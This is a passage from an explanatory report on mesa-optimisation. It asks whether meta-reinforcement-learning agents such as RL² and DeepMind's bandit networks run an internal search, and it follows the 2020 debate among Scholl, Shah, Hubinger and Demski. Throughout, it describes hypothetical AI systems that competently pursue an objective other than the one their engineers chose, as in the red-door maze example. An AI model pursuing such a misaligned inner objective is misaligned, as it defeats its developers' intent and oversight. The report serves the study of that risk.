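# Do meta-learning systems give rise to learned optimisers?

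## What is a learned optimiser, and what is a meta-learning system?

Engineers train a neural network by choosing a measure of performance and a training procedure, usually gradient descent. The procedure changes the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) in many small steps, each in a direction that improves the measure. Ordinarily the network stops improving when training stops. But in meta-learning, engineers train a network on many related tasks, and the finished network gets better at a new task while working on it, in some designs without any further change to its weights. Some process inside the network then does what a learning algorithm normally does from outside. AI safety researchers want to know whether that process is itself an optimiser because, if it is, the network might optimise for an objective other than the one its engineers chose.

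### Optimisers and mesa-optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced most of the vocabulary. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through a space of candidates (outputs, policies, plans or strategies) for those that score well on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches through settings of the weights for those that give a low training loss. A planning algorithm also meets it, because it searches through possible plans for those that do well.

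Something is an optimiser because it runs a search, not because it produces good results. The standard example, which Hubinger and colleagues credit to a 2018 essay by Daniel Filan, is a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle but runs no search; a person did the searching earlier, by considering possible tools for holding water and choosing the cap. Similarly, gradient descent optimises image classifiers for low error, but most of them do not optimise anything when they label a photograph. A network could, however, run a planning algorithm that predicts the results of several plans and chooses among them. If training produces such a network, there are two optimisers: the training process (the base optimiser) and the network (the mesa-optimiser). A network is called a mesa-optimiser because of the kind of algorithm it runs, and the term refers to the whole network, not to a small agent inside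 it.

Each of the two has its own objective. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects among possible networks; in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, it is generally the expected total reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion by which the network's own search selects among possible outputs. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that gave good performance on the training tasks. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in training mazes where every door is red. An agent whose search selects for reaching red things would collect the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it would head for the red objects.

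A network that does not search has no mesa-objective. It still has what Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioural objective, the objective an observer would infer from its behaviour. But everything else has one too. A bottle cap's behavioural objective is to behave like a bottle cap, which is true but uninformative.

Evan Hubinger defended the structural definition in a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP. He argued that a network that searches and one that is a bundle of heuristics may behave identically on every training task, but very differently on new kinds of task. Observers cannot tell the two apart from their behaviour in training. He also wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimiser, which depends on the optimiser's internal structure, for instance on whether it is simple enough for gradient descent to favour it.

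The definition is hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed, and that researchers understood the insides of networks too poorly to say confidently whether a given network qualified. They were also unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent pursuit of an objective, which was their main concern. Much of the disagreement over meta-learning arises because the definition concerns a network's internal structure, while for years almost all the evidence was about behaviour.

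"Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", with "mesa" meaning below and "meta" above. In meta-optimisation, somebody gives a system the job of optimising. For example, an engineer might build a second learning system to tune the gradient descent process that trains the first. In mesa-optimisation, the assigned job can be anything, such as getting through mazes, and the trained network comes to optimise because doing so helps with the job. Both terms can apply to the same arrangement. Hubinger said on AXRP that once the network being trained develops an optimisation procedure, gradient descent has become a meta-optimiser. The important difference for safety is whether anyone intended the lower optimiser and chose its objective. TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent with a built-in tree search, is an optimiser by design. Hubinger and colleagues mention it mainly to suggest that a sufficiently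 flexible network might learn something similar unaided.

### Where the adaptation happens

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes meta-learning as extracting general knowledge from a distribution of distinct but related tasks, so that a model can adapt to a new task from little data. In the paper's example, an ordinary classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs is no help with horses. A meta-learner instead trains on many small problems (cats against dogs, cats against horses, and so on), with only a handful of pictures per species. It learns to tell any two animals apart from a few examples, and this skill carries over to the next problem.

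For reinforcement learning, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, put this formally. A learning algorithm is a function $f$ that takes the data $\mathcal{D}$ collected in a task and returns the parameters $\phi$ of a policy, the rule by which the agent picks actions. Meta-learning makes part or all of that function trainable:

$$\phi = f_\theta(\mathcal{D}).$$

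Running $f_\theta$ on a single task is the inner loop. The outer loop adjusts the meta-parameters $\theta$ so that the policies the inner loop produces do well on average over the task distribution. Meta-training needs far more data than ordinary training, but the resulting learner learns quickly on the tasks it was made for. It may do badly on tasks unlike those it trained on. Designers have a lot of freedom in choosing what $f_\theta$ is and what it changes.

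One option is a network that outputs changes to another network's weights. Machine-learning engineers call such a network a "learned optimiser", an unfortunate name because it also suggests a mesa-optimiser. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) presents a recent example, a small network that replaces Adam, the hand-designed rule used in most large training runs. At each training step, the network takes in features computed from current and past gradients for each weight of the model being trained, and outputs a proposed change to that weight. Fixed, hand-written operations then rescale the proposed changes, and the user still sets the overall step size. Meta-training took 4.5 hours on a graphics processor and used four image-classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. The resulting optimiser was competitive with well-tuned Adam when training a GPT-3-style language model of 1.3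 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in its meta-training. VeLO, an earlier learned optimiser, took 4,000 months of computing time on Google's TPU chips to meta-train and, according to Moudgil and colleagues, did not generalise to models beyond 600 million parameters.

Researchers have opened up some of these networks. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained recurrent networks (networks with an internal state that carries over from one step to the next) to act as optimisers on four problems, from linear regression to the recognition of handwritten digits. The only input was the gradient. They looked for fixed points, states at which the network would stay put if no gradient disturbed it, and approximated the network's dynamics near such a point by a linear system. Along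 each independent direction $j$ of that system, the state follows

$$v_j^{k+1} = \beta_j v_j^k + \alpha_j g + \text{const.},$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $k$ counts the steps. This is the textbook rule called momentum, under which an optimiser keeps part of its previous velocity, with $\beta_j$ setting how much it keeps and $\alpha_j$ acting as a learning rate. In some of the trained networks the dominant $\beta$ exactly matched the best value that a search over hand-set momentum rules had turned up. The networks' updates also levelled off as gradients grew large, a soft form of what engineers know as gradient clipping, and the same analysis turned up learning-rate schedules and ways of adapting the learning rate. So gradient-based training can rediscover pieces of optimisation theory inside a network. It did so here, however, in networks whose entire job was to optimise, and on gradients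 of a loss that people had written down. That is meta-optimisation.

Another design leaves the inner algorithm alone and learns where it should start. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) is the best-known case, and Beck and colleagues set out its version for reinforcement learning. The agent enters a task with initial weights $\phi_0$, collects some experience, and takes an ordinary gradient step,

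$$\phi_1 = \phi_0 + \alpha \nabla_{\phi_0} \hat{J}(\mathcal{D}_0, \pi_{\phi_0}),$$

where $\hat{J}$ estimates the reward the current policy earns in that task. It then collects a second batch of experience with the new weights $\phi_1$. The outer loop asks how the reward in this second batch would have changed had the starting point been slightly different, and moves $\phi_0$ accordingly. After many tasks $\phi_0$ is a place from which one or a few gradient steps go a long way. There certainly is an optimiser at work when a MAML agent meets a new task, but the programmers wrote it, and it runs on the network's weights from outside.

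In memory-based designs, the inner loop is whatever a network with memory does with the history of the task so far. As that history grows, the network's activations change but its weights stay the same. Activations are the temporary values a network computes from its input and previous state. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to 2001 work by Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks to predict the values of an unknown function and at each step gave them the correct answer for the previous step. After enough training on functions of one family, the networks could approximate a new function without changing their weights. Beck and colleagues note that any policy that depends on its history will work, so the network need not be recurrent. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also adapt in their activations, and researchers have asked whether they do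 so by a kind of gradient descent.

Only memory-based designs bear directly on mesa-optimisation, because their designers don't specify an inner optimiser. They supply a memory, a stream of experience and an objective that rewards good performance, and gradient descent determines the rest. With a network that outputs weight updates, people assigned the optimising to the network, and with MAML they wrote the inner optimiser themselves, so finding an optimiser in either case would not show what training produces on its own. In this report, "inner learner" means the process inside a frozen network that improves its performance as it sees more of a task. The term leaves open whether that process optimises.

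### One training run

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) introduced the memory-based form of meta-reinforcement learning within weeks of each other. Their set-ups are nearly the same, but their terms differ. Duan and colleagues call the agent's whole time in one task a "trial", which may contain several "episodes", each a fresh attempt from a starting state, while Wang and colleagues call the whole time an "episode". The account below follows Duan and colleagues.

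At the start of each trial, the training program draws a task at random from the distribution and clears the network's memory. After each action the agent takes, the environment returns a new state, a reward, and a flag showing whether the episode has ended. The program feeds these into the network along with the action, and the network combines them with its previous hidden state to compute a new hidden state and the next action. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent receives only the state, but this one also receives its last action and the resulting reward, which is the information a learning algorithm would need.

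When an episode ends, the agent goes back to a starting state, but the hidden state carries over. In one of the tasks in *RL²*, the agent has to find a target in a maze, and the layout and the target's position stay fixed for the whole trial. A good agent explores efficiently in the first episode and goes straight to the target in the next, which it can only do if it remembers the first. At the end of the trial, the program resets the hidden state and samples a new maze.

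The weights change on a much slower schedule. After a batch of trials, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm nudges them towards higher total reward over a trial. In the notation of Beck and colleagues, the base objective is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT} \gamma^t r_t\right]\right],$$

with $\mathcal{M}$ the task, $\tau$ the agent's experience in it, $H$ the number of episodes in a trial, $T$ the length of an episode, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ a factor that discounts later rewards. Because the sum runs over the whole trial, an early action that earns nothing can still pay if it reveals something useful for later. And because the tasks call for different behaviour, no fixed routine scores well on all of them. Duan and colleagues conclude that the agent has to combine what it has seen and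 keep adjusting its strategy. The name RL² refers to the two speeds, a slow algorithm that shapes the weights and a fast one that the weights encode and the activations carry out.

The simplest experiment in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* uses a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers that pay out with unknown probabilities. For each new task, the program draws both probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and lets the agent pull 100 times. The network has 48 memory units and receives its last action, its last reward and the number of the current pull. Wang and colleagues trained it on 20,000 such tasks, then set the learning rate to zero so that its weights could no longer change, and gave it 300 new bandits. It still shifted towards the better lever as the pulls went on, about as well as algorithms that statisticians had designed for the purpose. When they removed only the reward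 input, performance fell to chance.

That last check matters for the question of objectives. During training, the network receives the reward as an input, and the base optimiser also uses it to change the weights. Once the weights are frozen, the reward is just another observation. If the network keeps pulling the rewarded lever, it does so because training left it with a disposition to respond to rewards in this way. It need not represent reward as something to maximise.

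*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes the trained network as a free-standing reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by a simple forward pass, changing its behaviour as it takes in each new data point. Such an algorithm may not be an optimiser in the structural sense. For example, a bandit player could adapt well by keeping a running tally of each lever's wins and applying a fixed rule to the tallies, without generating options and scoring them. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues judged that, of existing machine-learning research, the work of Duan's and Wang's groups came closest to producing mesa-optimisers. When Filan asked him on AXRP two years later how often trained networks are mesa-optimisers, Hubinger said he had no idea. He again offered RL² as the nearest case but would not call it a mesa-optimiser, because that required knowing that it searched, and nobody could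 yet look inside the network to find out.

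## Does learning with frozen weights count as evidence of mesa-optimisation?

Others in AI safety were less cautious than Hubinger. In 2020, several readers of an online forum for safety researchers took an account of DeepMind's meta-reinforcement learning as a sign that mesa-optimisation was common and hard to avoid. The dispute that followed was mainly about what the networks' improvement after training implied about the algorithm inside them.

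### How the first agents behaved

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) compared its networks with hand-designed methods. The tests were bandits with up to 50 levers and small decision problems with ten states and five actions, in which the agent had to discover where each action led and how much reward it gave. The table gives the average total reward in four of these settings.

| Task | Random choice | Best hand-designed method | Trained network |
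|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 10 levers, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| Bandit, 50 levers, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Decision problem, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Decision problem, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

The networks did best when they had few episodes. Ten episodes give too little data to work out a whole decision problem, so Duan and colleagues think it helps to stop exploring early, and their network had trained with exactly that limit. On the largest bandit, the network did much worse than the Gittins index. This method scores each lever on its record so far, and pulling the highest-scoring lever is the best strategy if the game goes on indefinitely and later rewards count for less. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method's choices, and it did as well as the Gittins method. The network could therefore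 represent a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

In the maze task, the agent trained on 1,000 small layouts and then faced 1,000 new ones. When it reached the target, it took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In 91.7% of the mazes, the second path was no longer than the first. In mazes larger than any it had trained on, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8 steps, and the second path was no longer than the first in only 71.4% of them. Sometimes the agent forgot where the target was and explored again.

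Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with regularities that a learner could exploit. In one set of bandits, the two levers' payout probabilities always added up to 1, so pulling either lever gave information about both. Networks trained on such pairs beat networks trained on independent levers, and did about as well as the Gittins index. They did worse when the levers were independent, because they had learned to assume that the probabilities added up to 1 and kept applying that assumption.

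Another bandit had eleven levers and allowed only five pulls per episode. One of the first ten levers, which changed from episode to episode, paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh lever paid between 0.1 and 1, and its payout multiplied by ten gave the number of the good lever. The network learned to pull the eleventh lever first and the good one from then on. This earns 20.55 on average, while trying the first ten levers one after another until the good one turns up earns only 11. The whole strategy fits in a table with a dozen entries: the agent starts with lever 11, goes to lever 1 after a payout of 0.1, to lever 2 after 0.2, and so on, and repeats its last choice after a payout of 5. It still looks like planning, because the agent gives up reward now for information that it will use later.

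Wang and colleagues also tried bandits whose payout probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard model of animal learning, estimates each lever's value and moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome. The network earned more than this rule did, even with the best fixed fraction. The rule fitted the network's choices better when the fraction could vary, and the fitted fraction was higher in the episodes with fast changes, so the network was adjusting how fast it learned.

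The closest experiment to a test for internal search is the "two-step task", which neuroscientists use to distinguish planning from habit. The agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to state A three times out of four and otherwise to state B, and the second does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which state is better varies between episodes. If the agent takes the first action, happens to land in B and is rewarded, an agent acting from habit repeats the first action. A planner that knows the odds switches to the second action, which is more likely to lead back to B, and the network did the same.

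Neuroscientists conventionally read this pattern as a sign of look-ahead. Wang and colleagues, citing 2015 work by Thomas Akam and colleagues, pointed out that the sign is unreliable and suspected that their own network was not planning. An agent can make the same choices by following a fixed rule: after a win in B or a loss in A, take the second action, and otherwise take the first. In a later analysis, the DeepMind group compared a planning agent with one that only worked out which state was currently rich and looked up a stored value for each action. The two earned about the same reward, so training that selects for reward would have done little to favour the planner on this task.

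Wang and colleagues also adapted an experiment that Harry Harlow published in 1949. Harlow offered monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and replaced both objects after a set number of trials. With enough practice, the monkeys needed only one trial to know which object to pick. In the adapted version, the network saw two photographs on a simulated screen and selected one by turning towards it, for a reward of 1 or −1. When tested on photographs it had never seen, it chose correctly from the second trial on, whatever it had picked in the first. With the better of two architectures, only 43% of training runs reached the maximum score.

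### The prefrontal cortex hypothesis

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) proposed that the brain contains the same arrangement. In the standard theory, the neurotransmitter dopamine signals how far a reward differs from what the animal expected, and this signal strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. But recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, show activity that also looks like reinforcement learning. This activity reflects recent choices and rewards and combines them into an estimate of each option's value. Neuroscientists thus seemed to have found two learning systems, with no clear account of how they were related.

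Wang and Kurth-Nelson suggested that one learning system in the brain trains another. They started from three premises: the prefrontal cortex and the regions it connects with form a recurrent network, dopamine adjusts the connections in that network by a simple form of reinforcement learning, and animals face a series of related tasks. They argued that when all three hold, slow learning in the connections creates a second, faster learning algorithm in the network's activity.

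To support this, they trained a network like the one from 2016 on tasks that monkeys and people had performed in other laboratories. In one, monkeys looked at one of two targets to get juice, and each target's chance of giving juice changed occasionally. The monkeys chose each target roughly in proportion to what it yielded. The network did the same with its weights frozen, and some of its units carried the same information found in monkeys' prefrontal neurons, such as the last action, the last reward and the current value of the choice. Another task alternated between stable and volatile periods. People learn faster in the volatile periods, and so did the network. Its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude above the 0.00005 the training algorithm had used on its weights, and about 37% of its units tracked the volatility.

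In a supplementary test, the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked volatility most closely, and the network learned more slowly. The 2016 papers offered hardly any evidence of this kind about a network's internals. The result indicates that the network keeps an estimate of how fast things are changing and uses it to set how much weight to give new outcomes. It does not need to generate and compare options to do either.

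The evidence about the brain is weaker. Wang and Kurth-Nelson looked only for broad qualitative resemblances, and acknowledged that their model left out many details of anatomy and physiology. A network that behaves like a monkey on a handful of tasks makes the hypothesis plausible, but other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

### The claim that learning algorithms appear spontaneously

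Adam Scholl wrote the account that set off the dispute in 2020. He based it on the 2018 paper and an interview with Matt Botvinick, who directed neuroscience research at DeepMind and had worked on both papers. Botvinick recalled that his group had trained a recurrent network on a series of related tasks, and a second learning algorithm had unexpectedly appeared, although they had not been trying to design a meta-learning algorithm. Scholl identified three conditions that seemed sufficient for this to happen: the system has a memory, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains its weights, and the training tasks resemble one another.

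Because these conditions are so general, Scholl concluded that learning algorithms may have a strong tendency to produce other learning algorithms. He called the DeepMind result "a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization" and tentative evidence that the tendency towards it is strong. He later added a note that Shah and Hubinger disagreed.

The inner learning procedure was "spontaneous" in the sense that nobody wrote it or told the network to have one. But the 2016 paper presents the method as an extension of Hochreiter's earlier work on recurrent networks that learn with fixed weights, and the experimenters chose tasks that an agent could not do well without adapting. They also gave the network its last action and reward as inputs, and listed these inputs as part of the method. Scholl's three conditions omit them, although the networks performed at chance without the reward input.

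### Why a good policy has to adapt

Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher who worked on AI safety, objected that none of this should have surprised anyone who knew the basic theory of reinforcement learning. His argument starts from the task. In each episode the agent faces a new bandit, and nobody tells it which lever is better. Theorists call such a problem partially observable, because something that matters for the choice is hidden from the agent. The agent's past observations carry information about the hidden part, so the best action depends on them. For a bandit, the expected reward from pulling lever $a$ after history $h$ is

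$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid h, a] = \sum_m P(m \mid h)\,\mathbb{E}[r \mid m, a],$$

where $m$ ranges over the bandits that the agent might be facing. As the history grows, the probabilities $P(m \mid h)$ change, and so does the lever with the highest expected reward. A policy that ignores its history cannot follow these changes.

Shah's next premise was that reinforcement learning tends to find near-optimal policies. He noted many exceptions, but thought none of them important here. If a near-optimal policy also has to depend on history, then training will tend to produce a network that adapts. Anyone who accepts both premises should have expected this result and has no reason to change their mind on seeing it.

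One of Wang and colleagues' bandits shows how simple the adaptation can be. One lever wins 90% of the time and the other 10%, and either is equally likely to be the good one. Over 100 pulls, a policy without memory earns 50 on average. A policy that remembers only its last pull, and stays after a win but switches after a loss, earns about 82. A third policy keeps a running score. It adds one for a win on the left lever or a loss on the right, subtracts one otherwise, and pulls left when the score is above zero and right when it is below. It earns about 89.4, while an agent that knew the good lever from the start would earn 90. No policy can beat the running score in this game, because both levers are equally informative and there is never a reason to pull the less promising one just to learn more. A network that had learned to keep this score would go on improving with frozen weights, exploring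 at first and then settling on one lever, without searching for anything.

Shah compared the bandit player with a network that plays the video game Pong. The Pong network moves its paddle based on where the ball is, which nobody finds remarkable, and the bandit player picks a lever based on its past rewards. He suggested that researchers speak of a "learning algorithm" in the second case mainly because the field has studied bandits for decades and has always used that term for methods that solve them. He objected to readers treating a predictable result as news, not to the term itself. He was willing to describe the bandit player both as conditioning on its observations and as having acquired a separate learning algorithm. In an early comment he had doubted that it was still learning once its weights were frozen, but he later agreed that learning, as he understood the word, took place in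 its activations.

He also thought people were conflating two questions about how likely mesa-optimisation is: whether a network's weights encode a search algorithm, and whether a trained policy will learn without gradient descent. He thought the bandit experiments gave almost no evidence on the first. On the second, he could not imagine an intelligent system that did not learn this way.

Shah's second premise is less secure than the first. The networks of Duan and colleagues fell short on the largest bandit, and more than half of the training runs on the Harlow task did not reach the maximum score. In 2016 it was worth finding out whether ordinary reinforcement learning could discover history-dependent policies at all, especially from images. The experiments answered that question, which is about the power of the training method rather than the algorithm the trained network runs.

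Scholl replied that the DeepMind researchers seemed to think they had found something new, and that most of them had published on machine learning before. Shah conceded that this counted against his claim that the result would be obvious to specialists. Scholl also cited the two-step task as evidence of look-ahead, which he took to be a description of search. He attributed the experiment to OpenAI, but it was run by Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, who themselves doubted that interpretation.

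His other example did come from Duan and colleagues' paper. He found it hard to imagine how an agent could reach the target in a maze quickly and reliably without searching for it. The agent does search the maze by walking around in it, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search inside the network, through possible routes or plans. An agent can explore a maze with a simple rule, such as following the left-hand wall, and can return to the target by remembering which way it turned. The drop from 52.4 to 39.1 steps does not distinguish such an agent from one that compares routes internally.

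Scholl joked that he had become a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search nearly everywhere. Shah replied that under such a broad definition, any generally intelligent agent is a mesa-optimiser because it can learn quickly. The probability that advanced systems will be mesa-optimisers is then close to 1 before any experiment is run, so experiments can't raise it much.

Scholl had one argument that did not depend on the networks. If Wang and Kurth-Nelson are right about the prefrontal cortex, and if people search for plans with their prefrontal cortex, then at least one learning system of this kind has produced a learner that searches. He thought the main difference between the brain and DeepMind's networks might be scale. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on an uncertain hypothesis about the brain. It also assumes that dopamine-driven training produced the search, when evolution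 could have built some of it in.

### What the behaviour leaves open

Hubinger agreed with Shah, writing that the result was not new and was not really evidence about mesa-optimisation, because it did not reveal the models' internal structure. Scholl found this puzzling, since Hubinger and colleagues had named the same experiments in 2019 as the closest existing research to producing mesa-optimisers. The two statements are compatible. The experiments came close to the subject by putting a network in a situation where an inner optimiser would be useful, but they measured only the network's behaviour.

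Nevan Wichers, another commenter, made the same point by suggesting that the policy might pick whichever image had led to the highest reward in the last ten steps, except for one time in ten, when it would choose at random. Such an agent would adapt without considering possible actions or evaluating them with a utility function.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that this underestimated the networks. Researchers in the field argue that the networks use a better method than following the latest winner, in which their activations track sufficient statistics, meaning a summary of the history that preserves everything relevant to the choice. The running score in the example above is one such summary. A network that maintains one can act as if it were doing full Bayesian inference about which bandit it faces, although training has already done the computationally demanding part. Branwen quoted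 a 2002 description by the researcher Michael Duff, in which a slow computation "compiles" a learning strategy in advance, and an agent then loads and runs it.

The evidence favours Branwen's account over Wichers's particular rule. A crude rule with a fixed memory would not learn faster in volatile periods or have units that track volatility. But this does not make the network's computation any more like search. If training has compiled the strategy, the base optimiser has already compared the alternatives, and the network only has to update a few totals and apply a decision rule to them. On this account, the network resembles Filan's bottle cap more than a planner.

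### Why the weights do not do the learning

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded to Scholl's account by asking why training would build a reinforcement-learning algorithm inside the network when the engineers had already supplied a sophisticated one that could learn good values. He suggested two possible reasons. Rewards might be so rare that the outer algorithm learns slowly, and an inner algorithm could help by giving itself more frequent feedback. Or the outer algorithm's learning rate might be too low or too rigid, and the inner one could adjust its own.

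Hubinger proposed a simpler reason: the outer algorithm changes the weights only after the agent has acted. If acting well during an episode requires learning during that episode, the network has to do that learning itself.

Another commenter objected that this is not true of reinforcement learning in general, because an engineer can update the weights after every observation. The commenter expected that a recurrent network would still learn to learn in that case. Hubinger answered that even then, the update for an action comes after the action. If every efficient algorithm for choosing well must perform some operation on the current observation, the network must perform it, because gradient descent cannot do so in time. The commenter accepted this argument but doubted that it explained an inner learning algorithm. They thought that what a network does within a single step is better described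 as computation, because learning means a lasting change. Such a change has to carry over to the next step, and by then a weight update could have made it instead.

Hubinger offered language modelling as a counterexample. To predict how a person will continue a text, a model has to learn from the text so far what that person is trying to do. The commenter agreed that this is learning in the everyday sense, but pointed out that a task can require such learning without requiring an inner reinforcement learning algorithm.

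In the experiments of Duan and colleagues, Hubinger's explanation is true by design, since their program changed no weights until it had collected a whole batch of trials. It fits the Harlow task less well, because Wang and colleagues trained that network on stretches of 100 steps, in episodes of up to 3,600, so the weights could change in the middle of an episode. For the general case, the commenter's own suggestion seems more useful. Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps, and the settings that suit different bandits may be far apart, whereas one surprising payout can change the activations completely. Another commenter added that a specialised algorithm can be much more efficient than a general one. For example, OpenAI's robotics project Dactyl used a general training algorithm to produce a network that adapts quickly to many variations of a robot hand but would be useless for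 the video game Dota 2. This fits the results on correlated bandits, where specialised networks were fast as long as their assumption held.

These explanations all explain why training would favour fast adaptation in the activations, but none explains why it would favour a search there. Hubinger remarked that he and Shah were making the same point, and Shah agreed. If a network has to learn during the episode, its policy has to depend on its history.

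### Search, control and the rainy days

Demski's more lasting contribution was to separate several things that people had been calling mesa-optimisation. He had earlier distinguished selection from control. A selection process can try many options and keep the best, as a chess program does with possible moves. A control process, such as a thermostat, acts only once in each situation and steers towards a result by reacting to what happens. A network that runs a selection process internally is a mesa-searcher, which is what Hubinger and colleagues had meant by a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-controller steers towards some outcome with rules like a thermostat's. Demski took Wichers to be saying that the bandit networks might be only mesa-controllers.

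Demski doubted that a controller is much safer than a system that searches, even though a controller does not devise strategies from a model of the world. A network that has memorised the results of a search can behave just as the search would have, which makes it just as worrying. A commenter called Vaniver pointed out that a system that cannot do calculus may still get excellent answers from well-tuned linear estimates, and suggested that a good enough collection of control rules might likewise approximate a search. The danger that concerned Hubinger and colleagues, a system that competently pursues the wrong objective, may therefore not depend entirely on search. A controller and a searching system still differ in situations where no search has been done in advance.

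Demski also introduced the term "mesa-learner" for a network that has acquired a general-purpose learning algorithm. To show how hard it is to tell when a network qualifies, he imagined a system that predicts the weather in a series of increasingly complicated worlds. The probabilities below are invented to make his cases concrete.

In the first world it is usually sunny, and rain always lasts two days. A predictor learns that a second rainy day follows the first, and nobody would say it is learning when it makes that forecast.

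In the second world, rain follows a sunny day 10% of the time and a rainy day 70% of the time. A single rainy day raises the frozen predictor's forecast of rain from 10% to 70%, so it does much better on the rest of a wet spell. A table with two entries can produce this improvement, which an observer might call one-shot learning.

In the third world, the longer it has rained, the more likely the rain is to go on. Suppose that the chance of another rainy day is 2/3 after one day of rain, 3/4 after two and 4/5 after three, or in general

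$$P(\text{rain tomorrow} \mid k \text{ rainy days}) = \frac{k+1}{k+2}.$$

The frozen predictor becomes more confident and more accurate with every wet day. After a run of $k$ rainy days, it forecasts rain with probability $(k+1)/(k+2)$. A statistician would use the same formula to estimate an unknown rate of rain if all rates had seemed equally likely beforehand. A system that has stored these fractions in a table would make the same forecasts as one that infers a hidden rate.

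In the last world, the rules of the weather change over time. For a while rain and sun alternate, then each day is independent of the one before, then long wet spells become more likely to break, and then a pattern such as two days of rain and one of sun repeats. A table covering every case would have to be enormous. Demski suggested that at some point it becomes easier for training to find a general method of adapting than to store every special case, and a system with such a method might count as a mesa-optimiser. Until then, the predictor just has a very good model of the weather, with no second model or new agent inside it.

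Demski added one more possibility, which he called task location, in which a system identifies a task among those it has already learned. The blogger nostalgebraist had argued that the examples in a prompt do not teach arithmetic to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but only indicate that it should use the arithmetic it has already learned. One sign of the difference between locating a task and learning it is that GPT-3, with its weights frozen, could not pick up the same skills in an alien language. Demski admitted that the boundary is blurred. A parody of *Harry Potter* in a style that the model has just been shown is a new task in one sense, but it relies heavily on what the model had already learned.

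Demski said he had no idea whether the reinforcement-learning agents were true mesa-learners or merely had good models. The results Wang and colleagues reported fit task location better. Every test task came from the family the network had trained on or a closely related one. The photographs in the Harlow task were new, but the network had already trained on many thousands of episodes in which one of two pictures was correct, so it only had to find out which. Networks trained on correlated levers did not adapt when the levers became independent. There was some transfer, as networks trained on easy correlated bandits also did well on hard ones, but the levers were correlated in both.

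He was also struck that people treated continued improvement as a sign of inner optimisation in the reinforcement-learning agents, while hardly anyone said so of GPT-3, which improved in the same way. He saw no reason why the inner learner should be more of an agent in one case than in the other, even though text prediction sounds harmless and reinforcement learning sounds like the pursuit of goals. GPT-3 carries no memory from one word to the next, but rereading the whole preceding text each time seems to work just as well.

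Demski originally called the DeepMind result significant evidence that mesa-optimisation is common, but after Shah's criticism he changed this to a small amount of evidence. He was still more worried than before, because he now pictured a continuous range from simple conditioning to general learning and expected larger systems to move further along it.

### The default conditions of reinforcement learning

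*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), an essay by Lee Sharkey, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, went further than Scholl in arguing that the conditions for learned optimisation are general. Sharkey listed four conditions: the agent's observations must carry information about reward, they must also carry information about its past actions, the agent must have persistent memory, and it must train on a distribution of tasks. The first two let the agent judge whether its actions brought it closer to something valuable, and memory lets it refine that judgement as it goes along. Without a variety of tasks, it could learn one fixed sequence of actions instead.

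Sharkey then argued that ordinary reinforcement learning meets all four conditions. In most games and robotics tasks, agents observe the results of their actions, and reward comes from recognisable states of the environment. Capable agents usually have a memory, and those without one can leave traces in their surroundings and read them later. Even a single maze is a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from random positions, or if randomness in its choices brings it to the same spot by different routes. He admitted that this last argument was somewhat pedantic and blurred the line between RL² and an agent that merely adapts during a task.

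Sharkey counted RL² as a form of learned optimisation, so the title of the essay follows from his list. It does not follow under Hubinger and colleagues' narrower definition. Sharkey himself wrote that the concern is agents that have learned to search or plan, not RL². He expected learned planning to emerge, mostly because of the mathematical form of the objective that such agents are trained on, but he called the existing signs of it weak. If nearly every reinforcement-learning agent adapts in its activations, then observing this in a particular agent does very little to distinguish it from the others. Sharkey's claim thus strengthens Shah's objection.

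### The size of the update

Bayes' rule shows where the two sides parted. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that a trained network searches internally, and $A$ the observation that it adapts with frozen weights. Then

$$\frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(\text{not } S \mid A)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(A \mid \text{not } S)}.$$

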